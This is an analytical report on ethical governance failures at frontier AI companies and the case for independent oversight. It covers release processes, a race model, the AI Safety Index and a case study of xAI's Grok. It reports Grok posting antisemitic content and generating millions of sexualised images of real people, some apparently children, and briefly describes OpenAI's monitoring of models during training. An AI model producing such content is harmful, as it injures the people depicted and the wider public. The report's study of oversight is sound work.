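# Ethical Governance Failures at Leading AI Companies and the Case for Independent Oversight

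## How a frontier model is released and what counts as a governance failure

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies build most of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (the developer of Grok, now part of SpaceX). These developers, or "labs", largely decide for themselves when a new model is safe enough to release. They choose the tests, run them, judge the results and write the public report. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, as saying at a workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

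Independent oversight means someone outside the company does part of this work or checks it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Whether that should change depends on what goes wrong now and whether an outsider would have caught it.

### From training to launch

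A frontier model goes through training, internal use, testing, safeguards, a release decision, a published report and launch, though these steps overlap and some repeat. Most large developers describe parts of this process in a safety framework, a written policy stating which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists common features, such as timetables for testing before, during and after deployment, but cautions that each policy is unique. OpenAI is a convenient example because it has published who decides at most of the steps, though other companies' arrangements may differ.

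Engineers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires tight security for a dangerous model during development, but requires most protections against misuse only at deployment, unless the model reaches the highest threshold, "Critical". That division looks weaker now that models in training can run code and reach the internet. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools, and described a wider system in which detectors watch the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. When the system raises a highest-priority alert, safety, security and research staff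 have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity, so technical staff have the power to stop it at this stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues for requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Developers often use a model internally before releasing it to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on this practice, describes the governance of internal use as apparently absent. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) wrote that companies were increasingly using highly capable models to automate AI research, still with limited outside oversight. They want developers to disclose what such a model can do, how staff use it, what safeguards surround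 it and how the company governs it. An unreleased model can still do damage because it may have access to the company's code and networks. OpenAI applies its framework to agents (models that act through tools over many steps) even when only staff use them, provided they substantially advance the capability frontier. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, allows internal use of a model once the company judges the remaining risk acceptable.

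The formal tests come next. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, internal teams usually assess first what the model can do, then whether the protections around it are good enough. For the capability stage, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model. It treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to extract more from a model after testing ends. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders. The panel can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper study, which may bring in outside experts.

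OpenAI's thresholds for these tests cover three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research) and apply to "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company handles lesser harms through other safety work, outside this formal sequence. The OpenAI document for regulators uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and adds manipulation and loss of control. For manipulation, though, the company thinks monitoring after launch will often work better than testing before it. A chatbot that harms users one at a time could pass through either process without approaching a threshold.

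Safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful behaviour, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its answers and monitoring accounts. When a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI staff write a report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches safeguards to each, gives evidence that the safeguards work and estimates the remaining risk. The advisory group can then recommend release, request more evidence or, if it finds the safeguards insufficient, propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

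OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's chair and, for one-year terms, its members, and can make decisions without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. One advantage of this design is that one identifiable person is accountable for the release. But that person is also accountable for the company's commercial results, and everyone with a formal say works for the company or sits on its board. The company arranges outside testing when it considers the testing warranted and finds it "available and feasible".

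When a developer launches a model, it publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. OpenAI commits to describing the scope of testing, the results in each area and the reasoning behind its release decision, with redactions to protect safety or intellectual property. The developer chooses what to redact. Brundage and colleagues found that cards vary widely in how they describe outside testing. Some mention it only in general terms, many omit details of the method, and some do not name the evaluators.

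The product keeps changing after launch, sometimes weekly, though the underlying model may stay the same. A developer can rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), connect tools such as web search or image editing, add features such as a memory of past chats, or train the model further. Each company decides which changes need a new safety review. OpenAI requires one when significant new features or other deployment changes mean that its existing safety reports no longer reasonably apply, and when an update raises capability unexpectedly. If a model fell below the thresholds, its smaller variants ordinarily need no additional measures. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports it prepares under European rules for its most capable models. It sees no need to update a report if the model's capabilities have not materially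 changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month.

These triggers mostly track capability and severe risk. A new system prompt that makes a chatbot more flattering, or more willing to discuss self-harm, may increase neither, so the people running the product could ship it without the advisory group hearing of it. Outside evaluators may miss the change too. Brundage and colleagues report that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside evaluators access for a new assessment, and an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

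### Governance failure

A governance failure is a harm, omission or broken commitment that the developer's own decision process could have prevented but did not. Models make mistakes that nobody can fully predict, so a chatbot that invents a court case after sensible testing has an ordinary technical fault. The same error is a governance failure if staff had measured how often the model invents cases and warned that the rate was high, and the company then marketed it to law firms as reliable. The false citation would be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the company knew and how it acted.

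Almost everything looks preventable in hindsight, so whether a company could have prevented a harm should be judged on what it knew at the time, or would have learned from a test it had the means and a reason to run. A developer that examined a risk properly but wrongly judged it small has made a misjudgement, which is less serious than a governance failure. A governance failure does not require anyone to be harmed, so a company that promises a safety report at launch and publishes nothing has failed even if the model turns out to be harmless.

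There are four types, each with an invented example:

- Nobody looked for the risk. A developer adds voice calls to its chatbot and never tests how the voice responds to a child.
- Somebody saw the risk and management overrode the warning. Testers ask for three more weeks because the model gives dangerous advice on drug doses, and the launch goes ahead on the advertised date.
- The company approved the harmful conduct as policy. Written guidelines allow a shopping assistant to make up customer reviews.
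- The company concealed the problem or reported it late. A filter for weapons questions stops working in January, staff notice in March, and customers hear of it in September.

One episode can involve more than one kind of governance failure, and the kinds can be hard to tell apart. Brundage and colleagues describe how launch deadlines pressure safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. Narrowing the scope leaves a risk unexamined, while signing off early may mean that someone kept a doubt to themselves. An outsider looking at the finished product sees the same gap in the testing either way.

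### Five features of independence

Companies often call a review "independent" without saying in what respect. Five features matter, and a review may have only some of them. For example, a developer called Alder might hire a testing firm called Birch to examine a new model two weeks before launch.

| Feature | Alder and Birch | Independent in this respect? |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the reviewer | Alder picked Birch and pays its fee | No |
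| What the reviewer may see | Birch gets a version without refusals, and the model's written reasoning | Largely |
| Who sets the scope | Birch designs its own tests, on any subject | Yes |
| Who controls publication | Birch may publish only what Alder approves | No |
| Whether the review can delay or stop a release | Alder will launch on the planned day whatever Birch reports | No |

Birch's staff may be excellent and perfectly honest, but nobody outside would know whether Alder fixed everything they found or fixed nothing and kept the report private.

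OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes terms like these. The company says it offers to pay all its outside assessors (some decline), gives some of them models with fewer safeguards or access to the model's reasoning, and reviews and approves what they publish. It says the approval is for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and a careless report could indeed expose trade secrets or help somebody misuse the model. The company also says that payment never depends on the results. Brundage and colleagues consider that rule necessary but too weak on its own, because a reviewer may still suspect that future work or access depends on pleasing the client. They would prefer that reviewers be paid in ways that do not run through the company under review.

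How much a missing feature matters depends on the failure. If Alder never thought to look for some danger, Birch has a decent chance of finding it because Birch can choose the scope of its tests. If Alder already knows about the danger and means to launch anyway, another test result adds little, and Birch would need the right to publish or to delay the release. If the failure is a harmful policy, even complete access to the model may not be enough, because Birch would have to read Alder's internal guidelines, which goes beyond testing.

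### Testing a model, auditing a company

A test measures a property of a model, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests, whether it can break into a computer, or whether it deceives its user. In an audit, outsiders use non-public information to check a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which establishes whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it. An assessment involves one or both, and an audit is an assessment systematic enough to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the company meets the standard. They use four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit deserves.

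The term "auditing" has no settled meaning. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists "adversarial auditing" among the company's methods, using the term to mean stress-testing a model's behaviour. This may be valuable, but as Brundage and colleagues use the terms, it is a test rather than an audit.

Suppose Birch reports that Alder's model refused 97 of 100 dangerous requests. Even if the figure is correct, it doesn't show whether Alder released the version Birch examined, whether the filter was still on a month later, or whether Alder's own staff had objected to the launch. Answering those questions requires access to deployment records, decision logs and incident reports, as well as conversations with employees. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a result about one component as if it established the safety of the whole system. In their account,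 risk comes from software, computing hardware and governance acting together, and a model can cause harm without being released to the public.

According to Brundage and colleagues, full frontier auditing did not yet exist in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and most of their work examined what models can do or tend to do, with little attention to how companies make decisions. Auditing also has weaknesses. It can become a box-ticking exercise, and an auditor who reads the paperwork without testing the model may miss problems that a competent tester would find quickly. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors judge a company against its stated policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practice. If the company has promised nothing about a risk, no law covers it and competitors do no better, an auditor has very little to judge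 the company against.

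## Why leading capability and weak governance occur in the same company

A company can build one of the world's best models and still have a poor process for deciding whether to release it, because the two take different resources. A strong model also brings customers and publicity within days, while a good release process mostly prevents problems that outsiders would never have heard about.

### Pressures on the release decision

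Anyone can look up which company has the best model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, combines ten measures of coding, science, office work and other skills into one score. Arena ranks models by having users compare two answers and vote for the better one. According to MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), a bank's summary of Arena data, the order changed dozens of times in three years, and the gap between first and tenth place was often not statistically significant. A modest improvement can therefore move a company up several places, and customers hear about it immediately.

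Harm appears more slowly and falls mostly on people outside the company. If a chatbot encourages somebody to stop taking their medication, that person is harmed first, and the company faces consequences only if someone connects the injury to the chatbot and then sues or goes to a regulator. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, lists self-harm, wrongful deaths and AI-associated psychosis among the harms that benchmarks miss, many of which are difficult to quantify, attribute or compare. Existing rankings of model safety are narrower. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one in December that measures how reliably models refuse plainly harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It leaves manipulation and bias for later versions, so a model could score well and still flatter its users into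 bad decisions.

A company with enough money can make its models more capable faster than it can build the capacity to review them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI used 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train Grok-2, released in August 2024, and 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released eleven months later. That is about 17 times as much computing, though Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 figure speculative. Skilled people seem harder to get than chips. Forecasters at FutureSearch ranked xAI second of five leading labs for computing power and last for talent.

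A rich company can hire safety staff too, although the index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. But safety staff also need time with a finished model, which delays the launch, and the authority to hold up a release. Granting that authority requires no money, but executives have to give up some of their own.

Competition also shortens release schedules. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for roughly a year after March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. A four-week delay for extra testing would use up nearly a third of a three-month lead. In July 2026, xAI, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot all released new models within eight days, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Anthropic kept first place, but its lead shrank from four points to one.

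The person who feels this pressure most is often the one who judges the risk. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and its reviewers found similar arrangements elsewhere. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives, Meta's safety framework gives the board no power over deployment, and xAI's names no clear decision-maker. Somebody has to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers, and a safety officer who answers only for accidents might block everything. But a chief executive sees the benefits in this quarter's revenue and rankings and has only an estimate of the dangers.

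### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this kind of competition. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

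A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, 0.8 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower, and that e = 1. If the leader chose complete safety, its score would be −0.2, and the follower could win with any safety level below 0.7. The leader would then cut its own safety a little to get back in front, and the two teams would keep cutting in turn. The follower must be at least 0.3 less safe than the leader to win, so the cutting stops when the leader reaches 0.3. At that point the follower could win only by abandoning all precautions,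 which would make disaster certain. The leader wins with a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%.

In general, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. Halving e to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety to 0.6 and cuts the risk to 40%. The follower then gives up sooner, because overtaking the leader would give it a 0.3 chance of success, worth 0.3, and staying behind is also worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5). A narrower gap lowers safety and raises the risk. If the follower's capability were 0.7 and e were 1, the risk would be 90%.

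Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The model draws each capability at random between 0 and a number μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. A team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case lowering safety only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If μ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

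When the teams do know each other's capabilities, the same settings give 67% and 83%. Knowing how close a rival is makes the race more dangerous, which is worrying for an industry with public leaderboards. This result is about sharing information on capability, so it gives no reason to keep safety results secret.

The published model has no regulator, but a commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, suggested adding one. In the two-team example with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and e = 1, suppose that only the leader promises never to go below a safety level of 0.6. Its score is then at most 0.2, so the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.3, and the risk is still about 70%. If a regulator instead holds both teams to at least 0.6, the follower can't undercut the leader. The leader can then choose a safety level of almost 0.9 and still win, and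 the risk falls to about 10%.

Some of the model's assumptions fit today's companies well. Their capabilities are close and publicly known, and in the model a leader in that position can take few precautions without risking its lead. Several safety frameworks also let a company relax its requirements if competitors don't have similar ones, much as the model would predict. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Krishan (2026) that the people inside the labs feel "really trapped in this race".

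Other assumptions fit real companies badly. The model has one finishing line and one prize, whereas real companies overtake each other every few months and several earn money at the same time. A company that launches a month late loses some customers rather than everything, so real companies have more room for caution than those in the model. Precautions also don't always slow a company down. As the LessWrong commenter pointed out, an AI has to be safe in at least some respects to be useful, and few businesses would pay for an agent that deletes their files.

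The model is too optimistic in two respects, though. It lets only the winner cause a disaster, but a company in fifth place can release a harmful product too. A disaster in the model also wipes out every team's payoff, which gives each team a strong selfish reason to avoid one, but a real company whose chatbot harms a few hundred users may lose very little. The model helps show which way competition pushes companies and why one company's promise may not hold, but its percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts.

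### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. Its stated reasoning is close to the race model. The institute says competition may reward profits over safety, and it wants the index to create reputational pressure toward safety.

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. Seven experts volunteered to grade them: the AI researchers Stuart Russell, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, David Krueger and Yi Zeng, the governance scholar Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. They considered 37 indicators in six domains:

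- Risk assessment (6 indicators), including tests for dangerous capabilities and testing by outsiders.
- Current harms (9), including safety benchmarks, serious incidents, privacy and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4), meaning the quality of the company's written policy.
- Existential safety (4), or how well the company is preparing to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4), including legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
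- Information sharing (10), including published system prompts, incident reports and positions on regulation.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Each panellist then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, judging companies against an absolute standard instead of against each other. The institute converted the grades to a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the domain scores. Each domain therefore counts equally, even though existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten.

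The table shows the results alongside two capability rankings. The June column gives the score of each company's best model on Epoch AI's index, where OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The July column comes from Artificial Analysis, which uses a different scale and listed the companies with a model scoring above 50.

| Company | Safety score | Grade | Capability, mid-June 2026 | Capability, 17 July 2026 |
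|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 161.0 | 60 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 161.3 | 59 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 155.1 | 50 or below |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 154.6 | 51 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | 152.7 | 51 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | 153.2 | 50 or below |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 148.9 | 54 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 149.7 | 50 or below |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | – | 50 or below |

Anthropic came first in every domain except risk assessment, where the panel preferred OpenAI's broader range of tests and outside testers. But no company got more than a D+ for existential safety. None had run a controlled experiment on whether its flagship model makes people better at causing harm, and almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

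### Does capability come at the expense of governance?

In June, the three companies with the best safety scores also had the three most capable models. Excluding Mistral, the rank correlation between the safety and June capability columns is about 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if companies got ahead by neglecting governance, since the most capable ones would then have the worst grades.

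That figure is less solid than it looks. Epoch AI's margins of error overlap for many of the companies, and the order depends on the date. In June, xAI was last of the eight, 12 points behind OpenAI. Epoch AI finds that the best models improve by about 14 points a year, so xAI was ten or eleven months behind. After releasing Grok 4.5, it ranked ahead of Meta, Z.ai and Google DeepMind in July. The correlation falls from 0.94 to about 0.5 among the six companies that either appear above 50 in July or belong to the safety index's top three. On another measure, Arena, xAI was already second in March, just ahead of Google and OpenAI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). xAI's results suggest that a company can reach the frontier with a failing grade for safety.

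The institute selected companies partly by their position on Arena, so the index provides little evidence about whether capable companies are more or less careful than the rest of the industry. The institute also left out Moonshot, whose model ranked third in July.

It is unclear why the top three do better. Tegmark told Krishan that they might be good at safety because they are American, or because they are the richest and have been working on it the longest, but he declined to speculate. Wealth seems a plausible part of the answer, because it pays for both large models and safety teams. But xAI is American and had enough money to train one of the largest models in the world, so neither wealth nor nationality is sufficient.

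A comparison between companies also can't show whether each company faces a trade-off between governance and capability. A rich lab may have better tests than a poor one and still have to decide whether to run them for another month while a rival launches. Changes in the same companies' grades since the Winter 2025 index are slightly more informative. Of the eight companies graded both times, four got a lower grade, three kept the same grade and only Meta improved, during half a year in which models became much more capable. This is weak evidence, because the index added two indicators and a panellist between editions, and OpenAI, which fell from C+ to C, is only 0.02 points below the C+ boundary. Still, it gives no sign that governance improves by itself as capability grows.

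### Objections to the index

The grades depend heavily on judgement. The panel had no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, and not every panellist graded every domain. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether Google DeepMind's C for its safety framework reflects agreement or a B averaged with a D. Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud surely means nothing. But the institute publishes the evidence the panel used, so critics can regrade the companies themselves, and large differences, such as Anthropic's score being four times xAI's, are hard to attribute to panellists' personal preferences. Publishing the individual grades without names would answer much of this objection with little effort.

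Another complaint is that the Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI. Its home page carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and invites visitors to take action. Companies earn credit on one of the 37 indicators for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A company could reasonably disagree with the statement and still test its models carefully. Some panellists also have strong public views. In a comment the institute published with the results, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

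These complaints are fair, but they hardly affect the ranking. The two indicators are among ten in one of six domains. If we drop the information sharing domain and existential safety, which is closest to the institute's campaigning, and average the published letter grades in the other four, the only change in the ranking is that Alibaba Cloud moves ahead of Z.ai. Anthropic still averages only about 2.7. However, a panel of worried people might have marked every company too harshly in every domain. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the level of the grades, and the finding that xAI scored far below Anthropic is stronger than the finding that no company scored above a C+.

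The grades' dependence on disclosure is a harder criticism to answer. The institute can't verify what companies report, and it admits that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. A careless company with well-written documents might therefore get a better grade than a secretive one with excellent procedures. If the largest labs publish more, that could also explain part of the link between grades and capability. It is reasonable to give a secretive company a low grade for accountability, because the public can't rely on precautions it can't see, but that grade doesn't show that the company's products are more dangerous.

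The current harms domain depends least on what companies choose to reveal, because it draws on outside benchmarks and reported incidents. The ranking there is somewhat different, with Meta (D−) behind Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (both C−), though Anthropic is still first with a B−. xAI did not answer the institute's survey this time, so some of its low grades may reflect the missing response. Its F for current harms is harder to explain that way, because the panel cited reports of what people had used Grok to do in public.

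## Risk assessment before a product ships: xAI's Grok

In a risk assessment, a company decides what might go wrong with a product before testing it. A danger left out of the assessment will probably go untested. xAI's chatbot Grok caused two public scandals within about six months, in July 2025 and January 2026. Grok answers users on X, a social network in the same corporate group, and European law requires X to publish its risk assessments and pay for a yearly audit. Outsiders can therefore compare what the company wrote beforehand with what happened.

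### What an assessment should contain

The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms assess their risks every year. They must also do so before they launch any function likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks, as Albert explains in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025). The Act leaves the method largely to the platform, but a useful assessment of a new feature has to answer at least these questions:

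- What is changing, who will be able to use it, and what does it connect to?
- Who could it harm, including people who have never used the product?
- How likely and how serious is each harm, and what is the evidence?
- Which safeguards will prevent the harm, and has anyone tested them?
- How much risk remains, who accepts it, and what would make the company withdraw the feature?

A written risk assessment can still be inadequate. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a post for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), describes two assessments that the European Commission criticised. In a preliminary finding, the Commission called Meta's assessment of children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence about how many there were. The shopping platform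 Temu had relied on general information about online commerce instead of examining its own service, including whether its recommendations promoted illegal products.

### Grok 4 and the antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X began praising Adolf Hitler, posting antisemitic comments and calling itself "MechaHitler". The next day, xAI launched a new model, Grok 4. Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4 first for overall capability at the time, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google.

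xAI apologised for the posts and blamed an update to the software that passed instructions to the account. The company said that the update had been live for 16 hours, had made Grok echo extremist posts by X's users, and was separate from the underlying model. If so, even a thorough test of the model would have missed the problem. To catch it, someone had to try the updated account on a few provocative posts before the update went live.

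Grok 4 soon had related faults, which Nolan describes in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its name. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what xAI or its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the changes. The surname problem would have been hard to find in advance, because the meme was only a day old at launch. But a tester could have found the second fault just by switching on web search and asking for an opinion.

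xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. It had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which include a promise to be open about risk assessments and their results. The promise set no deadline for a system card, so xAI could argue that it had time, but it gave the public no test results at launch and did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a card existed. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and a break from the practice of other major labs. Marks works for a competitor, and Google and OpenAI had also released models before their cards were ready. xAI published a card for Grok 4 in August, about six weeks after launch.

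Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals" on Grok 4, but gave no results. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but without the results nobody outside xAI could judge whether the tests were any good. Tests of that kind usually cover weapons and cyberattacks, and do not measure how Grok talks to the public.

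### The image-editing feature

On 29 December 2025, X began letting users edit pictures on the network with Grok. A user could reply to a photograph of a real person with a few words, and Grok would post an altered version. Requests surged on 31 December after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. People asked Grok to undress women and children. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that some of the altered pictures showed children in sexualised positions or suffering physical harm.

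CCDH used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had made. It classified 12,995 (65%) as sexualised and judged that 101 of those (0.5% of the sample) probably showed children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that gives about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appear to show children. The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days were sexualised images of women. This share is lower, at 41%, but it is a minimum and excludes images of men and children.

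The figure for children is the least certain because it rests on only 101 images. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and the software may have misjudged some ages. Vergnolle's claim of "at least" 23,000 child sexual abuse images goes further than the sample allows, because 23,000 is a central estimate and a sexualised picture of someone who looks like a child does not necessarily meet a legal definition of child sexual abuse material. The totals also include pictures of adults who had consented or who do not exist. CCDH campaigns against X, which once sued it, but the newspaper's separate estimate is also in the millions. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images, also said that Grok had produced sexualised images of children, as PoliticsHome reported in *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation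 Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

X first restricted the feature on 8 January 2026, ten days after launch, by limiting it to paying subscribers. It tightened the restrictions the following week, after authorities in several countries had opened investigations. By 15 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still produced sexualised images, even when users said the people in them had not consented. It also mentions further restrictions on Grok that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, disclosed in October.

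X argued that its users were responsible. It said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and Musk said that the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship", according to National Technology News' *UK watchdog investigates X over Grok sexualised image abuse*. This defence has some merit, since people have long used photo-editing software to make fake nudes and few would blame the software company. Punishing offenders also leaves everyone else free to edit pictures. But Grok, unlike a photo editor, also posted the images it made, and punishment comes after the picture has spread. X had written in its own risk report the previous August that remedies were unlikely to restore victims of this kind of abuse to their earlier state.

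xAI had few people to look for such problems. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, when the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. Both numbers are second-hand, and X had its own moderators. But a team that size could hardly have examined every new feature, so xAI had to choose between hiring, launching less often and launching things that nobody had checked.

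### X's risk reports

X's (2025) risk report under the Digital Services Act describes the company's services at the end of June 2025, six months before the image feature. X wrote that all its products went through safety checks before deployment and that it had a process for assessing features likely to have a critical impact.

X's method begins with the risk before any safeguards. Staff judge how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, taking into account how badly it hurts people, how far it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. They then grade the company's safeguards and multiply the two scores to get the remaining risk. For the two harms that matter most here, X's results were as follows:

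| | Child sexual abuse material | Gender-based violence, including intimate images shared without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Likely to almost certain | Likely |
| Reach | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | No | Possibly, or not at all |
| Risk before safeguards | High | High |
| Grade for safeguards | "Managed" | "Defined" |
| Remaining risk | Low | Medium |

Both harms started out as high risks, but child abuse material ended up as a low one because X gave its own safeguards against it a better grade. This put the harm with the most serious consequences in X's lowest priority tier.

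Those safeguards were also better suited to pictures that people upload than to pictures that a chatbot makes. X checked uploads against digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and had connected its systems to StopNCII, a service that does the same for intimate pictures. But a picture that Grok has just made won't match any of those fingerprints. X had other detection tools, some of which it redacted in the published version, and it banned AI-generated abuse images as well as real ones. However, it admitted that it had "no proactive enforcement" against nudity posted without consent.

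The reach scores had a similar weakness. X estimated reach largely from the number of user complaints, and it had received relatively few about intimate images. A feature that hasn't launched has no complaints, so it would look safe by this measure. The New York Times estimated that Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. A reach score of "low to moderate" would have been hard to justify if X had considered the effect of a free, public undressing tool.

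X wrote in general terms that generative AI tools could increase the creation of sexual images without consent, and that a few incidents during the year had shown this. Yet Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok, the AI image tool built into X's own network.

Whether the Act required X to include Grok is disputed. X's report covers the service the Commission had designated, the social network, and X could argue that a chatbot from another company is a separate product. An analysis published by CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, treats this as an open question, though its author considers it clear that X had to stop much of the resulting material from spreading on its platform. Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links and concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, and that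 X should have assessed it in either case. This seems right at least for the image feature, which worked inside X, on pictures from X, and published its results there. Allowing platforms to exclude such a feature would also let them leave out the products they least want to discuss.

### What the auditors said

Each platform under these rules hires an outside firm every year to check its compliance, including whether it has properly assessed and reduced its risks. FTI Consulting audited X in the first round, in 2024. Albert reviewed the audits of all 19 services in that round and found that only X received a negative conclusion on these duties. FTI found basic gaps in how X assessed the effects of its recommendation system, moderation, advertising and use of data. In one case, X referred to a separate assessment of data risks but failed to produce it.

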